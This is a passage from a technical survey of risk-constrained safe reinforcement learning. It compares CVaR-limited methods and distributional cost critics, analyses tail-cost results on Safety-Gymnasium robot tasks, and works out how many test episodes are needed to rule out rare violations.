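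| Method | Limit in training | Runs with a collision | Average cost | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIA | CVaR | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |
| RCPO | Expected cost | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | CVaR, assuming Gaussian costs | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% |
| TD3 | None | 15.0% | – | 98.4% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |

He and colleagues point out that RCPO has a lower average cost than VIA but also a lower safety rate, and conclude that the check finds risks that average cost misses. The check ranks these two methods in the same order as their collisions do, but TD3, which has no limit, has the second-highest safety rate and collides in 15% of runs. The table also doesn't show that CVaR limits generally lead to safer actions, since the other two CVaR methods have lower safety rates than TD3.

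In runs that ended in a collision, VIA passed the check in 94.4% of states, probably in part because the check covers only the next control step. He and colleagues state that POLAR's guarantee covers only the range of actions, and that their collision check is a test on samples, not a proof that the robot stays safe over a whole run.

They then ran the policy 500 times on a real Clearpath Jackal robot in a laboratory. Collisions rose from 1.7% of runs in simulation to 8.0%, while the safety rate stayed almost the same, at 99.2%. He and colleagues take the stable rate as a sign that the safety margins carried over to the real robot, but the rate also did not reflect the nearly fivefold increase in collisions.

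The check takes about 2.5 seconds per state, or almost four minutes per run, so it is too slow to use while the robot is moving. It also becomes less precise as networks grow, so He and colleagues limited their networks to layers of 26 units.

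## Does learning the whole distribution of costs help?

An ordinary cost critic estimates only the average cost still to come, so it gives the steady policy and the one-in-ten policy the same estimate. A distributional critic estimates how likely each possible cost is. The learner can then compute a CVaR for each action in each state and learn from every recorded step, not just the few episodes in the tail of each batch.

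### A Bellman equation for a random cost

A Bellman equation relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. Let Z(s, a) be the random discounted cost still to come if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Then

Z(s, a) = c + γ Z(s′, a′),

where c is the cost of the current step, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and the equals sign means that both sides have the same distribution. To compute the right-hand side, take the cost distribution of each possible next state, multiply its costs by γ, add c, and mix the results according to how likely each next state is. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos proved in 2017 that repeating this calculation leads to the true distribution from any starting guess.

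For the robot with two brakes, the cost is 100 with probability 0.1 after the main brake has failed. The main brake fails with probability 0.1, so before that failure the cost is 100 with probability 0.01. The CVaR at ε = 0.1 is therefore 10, the same as the static value. The nested calculation gave 100 because it carried back only a single risk number from each state, while the distributional equation carries back all the probabilities.

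No critic can store an arbitrary distribution for every state and action, so each design keeps a summary.

### The Gaussian critic

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) keeps only the mean and variance and treats the cost distribution as Gaussian. The variance has its own Bellman equation. Without discounting, and if the cost of the current step is fixed, the variance of the future cost from a state is the average variance from the next states plus the variance of their means. In the two-brake example, the future cost after the first failure has a mean of 10 and a variance of 900. Before the failure, the average variance is 0.1 × 900 = 90 and the variance of the means is 9. The total of 99 is the exact variance of a cost of 100 with probability 0.01.

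Tang and colleagues used this critic for reward in simulated driving. They trained one policy that takes the tail fraction as an input, and it waited for wider gaps in traffic when the tail fraction was small. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC, 2021) applied the idea to a separate cost with a limit. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that also rewards the policy for staying random. The Gaussian assumption gives CVaR a closed formula,

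CVaR(C; ε) ≈ μ + σ · φ(Φ⁻¹(ε))/ε,

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ⁻¹(ε) is the point below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability ε. At ε = 0.1, the factor that multiplies σ is 1.755. The one-in-ten policy has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so the formula gives about 63, while the true CVaR is 100. A learner with a budget of 70 would accept this policy. For the one-in-a-hundred policy, the formula gives 185 and the true value is again 100, so the error can go either way.

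Among all distributions with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, the one-in-ten policy has the highest possible CVaR at ε = 0.1. For mean μ and standard deviation σ, the maximum is μ + σ√(1/ε − 1), which uses the same margin as the Cantelli constraint. At ε = 0.1 this is 3 standard deviations above the mean, while under the Gaussian formula it is only 1.755.

Errors in the probability of failure can be far larger. Tangri and Calliess found that a Gaussian underestimated this probability by factors of about 30,000 and 2 million. They used the measured means and standard deviations of their own policies, not a WCSAC critic's estimates, so the Gaussian assumption alone caused these errors. The factors don't carry over to CVaR, because at the ε of 0.02 they used, the Gaussian formula puts CVaR 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, and no distribution can put it more than 7 above.

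Anyone implementing the formula should also check the factor against its source, because Tang and colleagues print it as φ(ε)/Φ(ε). So does *Risk-sensitive Actor-free Policy via Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Sjölund, 2023), which credits the formula to WCSAC. Taken literally, the printed factor gives a CVaR of 32 for the one-in-ten policy. It also never exceeds 0.8, so a smaller ε would hardly tighten the limit.

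### Quantile critics

A quantile critic makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It keeps M cost levels θ₁, …, θ_M, each an estimate of a different quantile. The quantile at level τ is the cost that an episode stays at or below with probability τ, so VaR is the quantile at level 1 − ε. For an estimate θ and a sampled cost z, the training loss is

τ · (z − θ) if z ≥ θ, and (1 − τ) · (θ − z) if z < θ.

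This is the score used to check VaR estimates against data. For the one-in-ten policy and an estimate θ between 0 and 100, the average loss at τ = 0.95 is 9.5 − 0.05θ, which is lowest at θ = 100. At τ = 0.85, it is 8.5 + 0.05θ, which is lowest at θ = 0. The estimates therefore settle at 100 and 0, the only costs that occur.

CVaR is the average of the top quantiles. In the earlier example of ten episodes, a perfect critic with ten quantiles would learn the costs 0, 0, 2, 6, 10, 14, 18, 22, 48 and 80. Their average, 20, is the mean cost, and the average of the top two, 64, is the CVaR at ε = 0.2. The same critic gives the CVaR at other tail fractions without further training.

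In practice, the critic learns from incomplete episodes. It computes each sampled cost z by multiplying its own estimate for the next state by γ and adding the current cost. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes the quantile version of WCSAC, which uses an implicit quantile network. This network takes the level τ as an input and returns the cost at that level. To estimate CVaR, the learner draws levels at random between 1 − ε and 1 and averages the costs the network returns.

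Most implementations also use a quadratic loss when the error is smaller than a threshold κ, which makes training smoother but can distort small costs. Suppose a collision costs 1 and happens in 10% of episodes. With κ = 1, the estimate at τ = 0.95 settles at 0.68 instead of 1.

### Limits on several costs at once

Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, combined quantile critics with a trust region in a method called safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC). For its limit, SDAC computes the mean and standard deviation from the quantiles and puts them into the Gaussian formula instead of using the top quantiles directly. Even a perfect critic would therefore give the one-in-ten policy a value of 63. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is not coherent and may reduce uncertainty more than risk. They avoided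 a CVaR limit because its extra threshold can make training unstable.

When no policy in the trust region meets every limit, earlier methods reduced one violated cost at a time, while SDAC looks for the smallest policy change that reduces all the violated costs together and keeps the other costs within their limits. On three simulated legged robots, with limits on body angle, body height and foot timing, SDAC needed 1.93 times fewer steps than the next best method to satisfy all the limits. These runs used ε = 1, where the standard deviation drops out, so the gain did not come from controlling the tail. In four Safety Gym tasks at ε = 0.25, SDAC had 1.78 times fewer violations than the next best method.

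### Optimistic exploration

A learner that overestimates the tail cost of an action early in training will avoid the action and never collect the data that would correct the estimate. McCarthy and colleagues designed ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic) to address this problem. It extends WCSAC with several quantile critics that start from different random weights and whose estimates differ most where data are scarce. While collecting data, ORAC lowers each cost quantile by a multiple of the spread between the critics' estimates, raises the estimated reward in the same way, and shifts the agent's action a limited distance in the direction that improves these adjusted estimates. The final policy doesn't include this shift.

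The test case is a maze with two routes. The short one costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long one always costs 4. The CVaR limit is 5 at ε = 0.05. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short route has an average cost of 4.7 but a CVaR of 20, so only the long route meets the limit. If two critics estimate the long route's tail cost at 8 and 4, their average is 6, which is over the limit. ORAC subtracts twice their standard deviation of 2, which gives 2, so the agent tries the route.

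SAC with a multiplier on expected cost took the short route in all ten runs. WCSAC found the long route in 60% of runs and ORAC in all of them. When a guard was present in only 10% of episodes, WCSAC found the long route in 30% of runs and ORAC in 80%. The other WCSAC runs got stuck and took neither route.

The gains were smaller in two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 10. The table gives rewards with their standard deviations over ten runs, and the CVaR at the ε used in training.

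| Method | PointGoal1 reward | PointGoal1 CVaR | PointButton1 reward | PointButton1 CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC, ε = 0.5 | 33.8 ± 0.5 | 8.7 | 14.2 ± 3.5 | 11.9 |
| ORAC, ε = 0.5 | 34.2 ± 1.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 9.6 |
| WCSAC, ε = 0.25 | 32.1 ± 1.3 | 10.6 | 10.1 ± 3.7 | 11.4 |
| ORAC, ε = 0.25 | 32.8 ± 2.4 | 10.0 | 11.2 ± 3.1 | 12.7 |

Every difference in reward is within one standard deviation, and both methods broke the stricter limit in PointButton1.

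A third test used a simulated building whose temperature must stay comfortable through random power cuts. ORAC and WCSAC both met the CVaR limit of 720 at ε = 0.05. ORAC's reward was about 8% better than WCSAC's (−1,299 against −1,418), and it had 7% fewer temperature violations during power cuts. SAC with a limit on expected cost had a much better reward, −606, but its mean cost of 773 exceeded even that limit.

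### A price based on real episodes

WCSAC adjusts the Lagrange multiplier using the critic's estimate of CVaR, so if the critic underestimates the tail, the multiplier stays too low. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) instead updates the multiplier using the CVaR of recent episodes. It still uses an implicit quantile network for the policy updates. It also adds random noise to the training of several reward critics, so that they stay different and don't settle on a poor fit.

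They compared it with five other off-policy methods on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost budget of 25 and ε = 0.5. The method's mean cost was within budget in all ten tasks and the lowest in seven, counting one tie with WCSAC. It had the highest reward in four of the six speed-limit tasks but did less well in the navigation tasks. In PointCircle, for example, its reward was 47 and its cost 19, while an ordinary Lagrangian method had a reward of 70 and a cost of 4.

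Keswani and colleagues report mean test costs but not the CVaR that their method limits. The spread between runs suggests that the method didn't always control the tail. In the Hopper task, the cost was 12.5 ± 23.4 over five runs. Costs are never negative, so a spread this large means that at least one run averaged more than 50, twice the budget. A limit at ε = 0.5 is also fairly loose, because under their theorem on failure probability, a policy that meets it can still exceed the budget in up to 18% of episodes when the tail is exponential.

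### Events too rare for the critic

In a critic with M evenly spaced quantiles, the highest is at level 1 − 1/(2M). Any event rarer than 1/(2M) lies above that level, so even a perfectly trained critic does not represent it.

| Number of quantiles | Highest level | Rarest event that registers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 25 (SDAC) | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 32 (ORAC in Safety-Gymnasium) | 98.4% | 1.6% |
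| 500 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

For the one-in-a-hundred policy, the first three critics would put every quantile at 0. They would then estimate both the mean and the CVaR at ε = 0.1 as 0, when the true values are 10 and 100. An ordinary critic would at least get the mean right. Somewhat more common events, by contrast, can count too much in the estimates. If a policy costs 100 in 4% of episodes, one of 16 quantiles settles at 100, which gives the event a probability of 6.25%.

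An implicit quantile network has no fixed highest quantile level, but only 1% of the levels it trains on are above 99%, and it still needs recorded failures to learn from. In Tangri and Calliess's tests on IcyLake, CVaR-CPO used a distributional cost critic, but its estimates of the limit became noisier relative to their size as ε shrank.

### Discounted costs from a single state

The critic estimates the discounted cost from one state onwards, but the designer's limit applies to the undiscounted cost of whole episodes. With a discount factor of 0.99, a late disaster adds very little to the estimate. The estimate also leaves out the cost already incurred, unless the state includes the remaining budget. Without that information, an action with a CVaR of 10 can appear acceptable even when 20 of a budget of 25 has been used.

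Averaging over states can also hide risk. Suppose one starting state in ten always leads to a cost of 100 and the others always lead to none. The CVaR is then 100 from the bad start and 0 from the others, so these CVaRs average 10, but the CVaR over all episodes together at ε = 0.1 is 100. Kim and colleagues point out that WCSAC limits an average of this kind, which they think is why its cost hardly changed with ε in their experiments. SDAC averages the costs and squared costs over all starts before it computes the standard deviation, so it accounts for differences between starts.

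Safe Langevin SAC sets its multiplier using the undiscounted total costs of real episodes, which corrects the weight given to cost. But the policy still relies on the critic to learn which actions have high costs. If the critic estimates a tail cost of 0 for every action, increasing the weight has no effect.

### Errors passed back from step to step

A critic trained by bootstrapping, meaning on its own estimates for the next state, can miss a common failure. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of crashing at each of 1,000 steps, and a crash costs 100 and ends the episode. About 63% of episodes end in a crash. At the last step, a critic with 16 quantiles learns 0 for all of them, because the chance of a crash there is only 0.1%. One step earlier, its training target is a cost of 100 with probability 0.1% and otherwise the zeros it has just learned, so all the quantiles are 0 again. The same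 happens at every earlier step. A critic that learns only the mean would get the correct value, about 63 without discounting.

Longer training targets reduce this problem. Kim and colleagues train SDAC's critic using TD(λ), which takes a weighted mix of targets that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1, not the Lagrange multiplier. They set it to 0.97, so the targets look about 33 steps ahead on average. In the example, the probability of a crash before the target falls back on the critic's estimate is about 3.2%, which is large enough for 25 quantiles to register. However, longer targets vary more between samples. In a Safety Gym task, raising λ reduced violations but also reward.

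Keswani and colleagues show that the error in CVaR is at most δ/√ε, where δ is the critic's root mean square error over all the quantiles. That is 1.4δ at their ε of 0.5 but 10δ at ε = 0.01. A designer could lower the budget by this amount, but δ is unknown. Keswani and colleagues left the budget unchanged because the training loss quickly became small. That is weak evidence that δ is small, since the loss measures how well the critic fits its own targets. In the crash example, the critic that puts every quantile at 0 has an average loss below 0.1, although most episodes cost 100.

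### Which part does the work?

Ablation experiments, which remove or change one part of a method at a time, suggest that distributional critics contribute less to safety than intended. SDAC differs from OffTRC, an earlier method by the same group, in using distributional critics and in estimating policy changes with action values, which reduces noise when the data come from older policies. On one navigation task, a version with only the distributional critics earned about as much reward as the full method, but its cost settled above the limit. A version with only the action values reduced cost quickly but earned the lowest reward. So on this task, the critics mainly improved reward, and the action values kept the cost within the limit.

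How the learner computes CVaR from the quantiles also matters. McCarthy and colleagues compared two versions of WCSAC at ε = 0.5 with a limit of 10. Averaging the top quantiles of an implicit quantile network gave CVaRs of 14.3 in PointGoal1 and 25.8 in PointButton1. A version based on the Rockafellar–Uryasev threshold reduced them to 9.0 and 13.0, with slightly lower reward. In the maze, the threshold version never found the right route, so they used the averaging version there.

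ORAC's advantage depends on its level of optimism. McCarthy and colleagues tested five levels in PointButton1, and only the one from their main experiments met the CVaR limit of 10. The other four gave CVaRs between 10.3 and 14.3.

For Safe Langevin SAC, Keswani and colleagues found that noise in the reward critics raised reward and made costs steadier, while noise in the cost critic made training unstable. Lower values of ε, which make the limit stricter, reduced the average cost with little loss of reward. At ε = 1, where only the mean of the quantile critic is limited, the cost often exceeded the budget. The comparison supports a stricter limit, but it doesn't test whether a quantile critic is better than an ordinary one, because the ε = 1 version also used a quantile critic.

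## How costly are the worst episodes of trained policies?

Most published tests of safe reinforcement learning report only a policy's mean cost, which doesn't show how bad its worst episodes are. In an October 2026 preprint, Tetteh and Fleming measured the worst episodes of policies trained with standard methods, then tried to bring the cost of those episodes within budget.

### A hundred test episodes per policy

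The tests used navigation and running tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with a budget of 25 per episode and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In the navigation tasks, the robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push an object. These tasks are named after the robot, the job and the difficulty, so PointGoal2 is the harder version of driving a simple "point" robot to a goal. The running tasks, such as HalfCheetah and Hopper, are named after the robot.

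Tetteh and Fleming trained each policy for a million steps, ran it for 100 new episodes and averaged the ten highest costs. This average estimates CVaR at ε = 0.1, and they call a policy tail-safe if the estimate is at most 25. They also compare rewards, because a robot can reduce its cost by not doing the task.

The ten worst episodes can't have a higher total cost than all 100, so this CVaR is at most ten times the mean. A policy with a mean cost of 25 could therefore have a CVaR between 25 and 250.

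### Five standard methods on navigation

All five methods in the first test limit expected cost. Three add a Lagrange multiplier to an ordinary learning algorithm (SAC, TRPO or PPO), while CPO and FOCOPS build the cost limit into a trust-region update. The figures are averages over one to four training runs.

| Method | Task | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR, ε = 0.1 | CVaR / budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
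| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |
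| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |

No policy was tail-safe, but eight of the nine results also have a mean cost above 25, so the means alone would have shown that those policies were unsafe. For TRPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, the 90 lowest-cost episodes still had a mean cost of 40, so typical episodes were over the limit, not just those in the tail.

CPO is the one case where the mean hides how costly the worst episodes are. Its ten worst episodes had an average cost of 139 and the other 90 averaged less than 6, which gives a mean of 19. The CPO policies also earned only about a ninth of the reward of the best methods, so they had mostly stopped doing the task.

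It is unclear why so many methods broke the limit they were trained on. One possible reason is that training was short. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 23.5 on a Goal task, with a mean cost of 20.7 against a limit of 20. Another possible reason is that training applied the limit to a policy that picks actions at random around a mean, while the test always used the mean action.

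### Tightening the limit on navigation

Tetteh and Fleming then trained 38 policies, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1, with four kinds of stricter limit:

- Feasibility gating (13 runs) trains a reachability critic. In one version, the policy maximises reward in states that the critic predicts to be safe and reduces the predicted violation everywhere else.
- Budget as state (4 runs) adds the remaining budget to the state and penalises overruns, as Sauté RL does.
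- A tail-driven multiplier (12 runs) raises the price of cost according to the ten latest training episodes, using either their CVaR or their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
- A quantile critic (9 runs) with 32 quantiles penalises each action by the highest ones.

Of the 17 PointGoal1 policies with full test results, one had no limit, and none was tail-safe. As the penalty on cost increased, reward fell towards zero, but CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, rewards were also near zero and CVaR was between 200 and 420.

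One explanation they offer is that the hazards lie where the robot has to go, so a penalty on cost also discourages useful movement. That could explain the lost reward but not the high CVaR. Hazards on PointGoal1 don't move, so a robot that starts outside them and stays still should have a cost of about zero. The heavily penalised policies had higher costs than this and hardly more reward, which suggests that training failed to find even this trivial safe policy.

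The tail-driven multiplier was also based on very little data. The worst tenth of ten episodes is a single episode, so the penalty weight on cost depended on one number that varies widely from batch to batch.

### Running tasks and OQ-SAC

For the third experiment, Tetteh and Fleming adapted ORAC, McCarthy and colleagues' optimistic exploration method, to make OQ-SAC (optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC). OQ-SAC has three cost critics with 16 quantiles each and penalises an action by the average of the four highest. Like ORAC, it shifts actions optimistically during data collection. A quarter of each critic's training batch comes from the highest-cost tenth of stored steps.

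Unlike ORAC, OQ-SAC uses a fixed penalty weight on cost for each task. In a single run on the Ant task with an adjustable weight, reward reached 2,715 during training, but the final policy scored −628. Three runs with a fixed weight averaged 2,656. Because the weight is fixed, the budget of 25 plays no part in OQ-SAC's training. The designer chooses the weight, and testing shows whether the resulting policy is within budget.

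Each cell gives the reward, then the CVaR at ε = 0.1, averaged over three training runs (five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d). An asterisk means every run was tail-safe.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0* | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0* | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9* | 2,909 / 6.1* | 171 / 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8* | 551 / 54 |
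| PointGoal2 | 4.6 / 358 | −0.2 / 475 | 5.5 / 297 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 / 397 | −2.6 / 245 | 7.0 / 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 / 468 | −0.3 / 331 | 4.0 / 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 / 204 | 0.0 / 76 | 0.6 / 396 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on three of the four running tasks. On the fourth, Walker2d, one run in five had a CVaR of 28.3. No method was tail-safe on any navigation task.

PointPush1 is the clearest example of policies that stay within budget on average but have very costly worst episodes. OQ-SAC's mean cost there was 20, but its CVaR was 204. Since CVaR can be at most ten times the mean, nearly all of the cost must have come from the ten worst episodes of each run. SAC-Lagrangian showed the same pattern, with a mean of 8 and a CVaR of 76. Neither policy earned any reward.

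On the running tasks, neither of OQ-SAC's special parts proved necessary for tail safety. One variant penalised the mean cost (the average of all 16 quantiles), and another left out the optimistic shift. Both were tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper. On Hopper, both also earned more reward on average than the full method (1,246 and 1,162 against 877), although rewards varied a lot between runs. Tetteh and Fleming didn't test a version that removed both parts, and all versions kept the hand-picked penalty weight.

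Lowering the training budget on mean cost also made some policies tail-safe. With a budget of 10 instead of 25, SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on HalfCheetah with a reward of 1,693. With a budget of 5, both SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian were tail-safe on Hopper, with rewards of 1,000 and 1,319. Each result comes from a single run, and none of the tested budgets made PPO-Lagrangian tail-safe on HalfCheetah.

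The baselines may look worse here than they are. Tetteh and Fleming measured a mean cost of 308 for SAC-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah, while Keswani and colleagues report 7. Tetteh and Fleming also used the same penalty weight of 5 on every task for WCSAC, which had a CVaR of 180 on Hopper. They chose OQ-SAC's weight separately for each task, and it was between 20 and 30 on the running tasks.

### Safe episodes that also earn reward

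Tetteh and Fleming conclude that a policy's tail can be controlled when the policy reliably produces episodes that are both safe and high in reward. They ran one OQ-SAC policy per task for 200 episodes. All episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d stayed within budget, with median rewards above 2,900. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost no reward. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high reward, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

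This is plausible because the tasks differ. A running robot breaks the limit only by going too fast, so it can avoid all cost by running slightly slower, but a navigating robot has to find a safe path through a new layout in every episode.

However, this explanation is partly circular. If the ten highest costs in 100 episodes average at most 25, at most nine episodes can cost more than 25, so at least 91 are safe. If the policy also keeps a high reward, most of those safe episodes must earn a high reward. Tetteh and Fleming call the pattern an association that is neither necessary nor sufficient, but a final policy that controls the tail and keeps a high reward must have frequent safe, high-reward episodes. To predict which tails can be controlled, they would need to count such episodes before applying the tail limit, for example in a policy trained only for reward.

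They also tested the idea within one task by changing the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one OQ-SAC run for each number.

| Hazards | Reward | Episodes within budget | Reward in those episodes | CVaR, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

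CVaR rises with the number of hazards, except in the run with two hazards. In that run, the robot didn't do the task at all, but its six unsafe episodes still had an average cost of at least 177. With 16 hazards, more episodes were safe than with 8, but CVaR was more than twice as high. We therefore can't infer much about the tail from the share of safe episodes unless we also know how bad the unsafe ones are.

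No setting was tail-safe, even with a single hazard, so the test doesn't show where control becomes possible. It also used the same penalty, 0.06 per unit of cost, in every setting. At a reward of 27 over 1,000 steps, that makes one unit of cost equal to about two steps of reward, compared with about nine on HalfCheetah, where the penalty is 25. A higher penalty might have made the one-hazard policy tail-safe, since its CVaR was only 16 over budget.

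All of these results have two other weaknesses. Every task with a controlled tail is a running task and every task without one is a navigation task, so the effect of task type can't be separated from the effect of cost structure. Three training runs can also miss an unsafe policy. If Tetteh and Fleming had trained only three of the five OQ-SAC policies on Walker2d, they would have had a 40% chance of missing the unsafe one and counting the task as a success.

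### Navigation tails that other studies controlled

McCarthy and colleagues obtained much better results on modified versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1. Their episodes had 400 steps and a budget of 10, which keeps the budget per step the same. They trained for five million steps instead of one million and reported CVaR at ε = 0.25.

On PointGoal1, SAC-Lagrangian earned a return of 35.1, with a mean cost of 15.5 and a CVaR of 31.0 over the worst quarter of episodes. The mean cost of the worst tenth must be between 1 and 2.5 times that of the worst quarter, so SAC-Lagrangian's CVaR at ε = 0.1 was between 3.1 and 7.8 times the budget. Tetteh and Fleming measured 4.6 times the budget for the same method, which is within this range.

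The two studies disagree about whether a tail limit helps. ORAC brought CVaR at ε = 0.25 down to the budget while earning 93% of SAC-Lagrangian's reward, so the worst tenth of its episodes cost at most 2.5 times the budget on average. On PointButton1, it ended slightly over budget with 77% of SAC-Lagrangian's reward. The longer training, the adjustable penalty on cost and the changes to the simulation could each explain the difference between the studies. Nobody has yet run both studies' methods under the same conditions.

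*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) also shows that policies can be both safe and rewarding on at least some navigation tasks. It used a safety filter, which checks the agent's actions and steps in when one would be dangerous. With a filter that predicts danger by simulating ahead, the agent had no safety violations on Safety-Gymnasium's Goal and Circle tasks and earned at least as much reward as CPO and ordinary SAC. However, this filter needs a way to simulate the future, which the other methods don't have. A filter that relied on a learned value took less computation but allowed some violations.

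Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, tested eleven methods on level-2 navigation and two running tasks, with 20 million training steps and a cost limit of 0. Their method requires each update to achieve 75% of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region and uses the rest of the update for reward. On CarCircle2, a navigation task, 99% of its episodes had no cost, and its mean cost was 0.28. The worst 10% of episodes over all its runs therefore had a mean cost (CVaR at ε = 0.1) of at most 2.8. Some other methods earned more reward at a higher cost.

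Results on the harder tasks fit Tetteh and Fleming's account better. On PointGoal2, FOCOPS earned the second-highest reward, 6.5, but only 34% of its episodes incurred no cost. CPO reached 86%, with a reward of −1.5. Wagner and colleagues' method was in between, with 68% and a reward of 2.4.

### What a mean leaves out of a benchmark

In the same PointGoal2 results, the mean cost is a misleading guide to the worst episodes. Wagner and colleagues' method had a mean cost of 18, below the usual limit of 25. But all of that cost came from 32% of its episodes, which therefore averaged 56, so the worst tenth must have averaged at least 56. CPO's mean was only 9.3, about half as high, but its costly episodes were worse, averaging 66.

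Recent benchmarks still judge safety by mean cost. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a fast simulator with eight tasks and trains each policy for 500 million steps. A policy counts as safe if its average cost over 128 episodes is below 25, and the safe method with the highest reward wins the task. Under this rule, the one-in-ten policy would beat the steady policy if it earned slightly more reward. Reporting the tail would need no extra simulation, because the 128 episodes already include it.

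Papers on tail risk also often judge safety by average cost. In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train policies with a statistical model of extreme costs and report zero constraint violations during training. But their main plots compare the average cost with the limit, so "zero violations" means that the average stayed below the limit of 25, and individual episodes may have exceeded it. They also found that WCSAC broke the limit on HalfCheetah, whereas Tetteh and Fleming, and separately Keswani and colleagues, measured a cost of 0 for it there, so a baseline's results evidently depend heavily on who implements it.

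*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* explains that researchers usually set a different cost limit for each task, because a limit that is too loose or too tight makes it hard to compare methods. When every task had the same limit of 20, rewards on the Push and Button tasks fell to nearly zero for every method, including one that learned from the true costs. If a benchmark raises its limit until methods can earn some reward, the results show how the methods compare, but "safe" means only that a policy met that limit.

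*Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports reward, mean cost, the share of safe episodes and the cost that 90% or 95% of episodes stay within. PPO-Lagrangian's 90% level was far above the limit of 15. This level is the VaR, so it doesn't show how much the remaining 10% of episodes cost. Wagner and colleagues use "safe reward", which is the average reward when every episode with any cost counts as zero. A policy that earns 10 safely in half its episodes and incurs a cost in the rest therefore gets the same score as one that earns 5 safely every time.

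Tetteh and Fleming recommend reporting the tail together with how often safe episodes occur and how much reward they earn. How much the tail adds to the mean depends on the task. In the building simulation that McCarthy and colleagues used, each of the three methods had a worst 5% of episodes that cost only about 12% more than its average, so the mean alone would have been a good guide.

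## How much data does it take to learn about a rare violation?

Tetteh and Fleming tested each policy on 100 episodes. A policy that goes over budget once in 1,000 episodes would pass such a test with no violations nine times out of ten. Checking a finished policy for rare violations takes far more than 100 episodes, and finding a good policy takes even more.

### Clean episodes and the rule of three

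If a policy goes over budget in each episode with probability p, the chance that it stays within budget in all of n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So if n test episodes contain no violation, the designer can be 95% confident that the violation rate is at most 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

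A hundred clean episodes rule out only rates above 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean episodes. If each episode takes 100 seconds on a real robot, that is 35 days of continuous running. A test that allows for one violation needs about 47,000 episodes, and one that allows for two needs about 63,000.

Such a test also rejects many good policies. A policy with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 episodes without a violation. A policy needs a rate below about 1 in 285,000 to pass nine times out of ten.

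The rule applies to one policy chosen before the test. If the designer tests 100 candidates and wants 95% confidence that all the bounds hold, each candidate needs about 76,000 clean episodes, or 7.6 million in total.

General-purpose tests can need far more. The test that Lu and Yi run on a trained policy adds half of a safety margin ρ to the measured violation rate. For one constraint and 95% confidence, it uses

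2 · ln(40)/ρ² ≈ 7.4/ρ²

new episodes. With ρ = 0.35 percentage points, this gives the roughly 600,000 test episodes of their first experiment. But at ε = 1/10,000 the margin cannot be larger than 1/10,000, so the formula asks for at least 740 million episodes. The reason is Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average, which treats every yes-or-no event as if it were as noisy as a fair coin. A coin toss has a variance of 0.25, while an event with probability 1/10,000 has a variance of only 0.0001. At a limit of 13%, as in their experiment, the waste is small.

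### Twenty episodes out of a thousand

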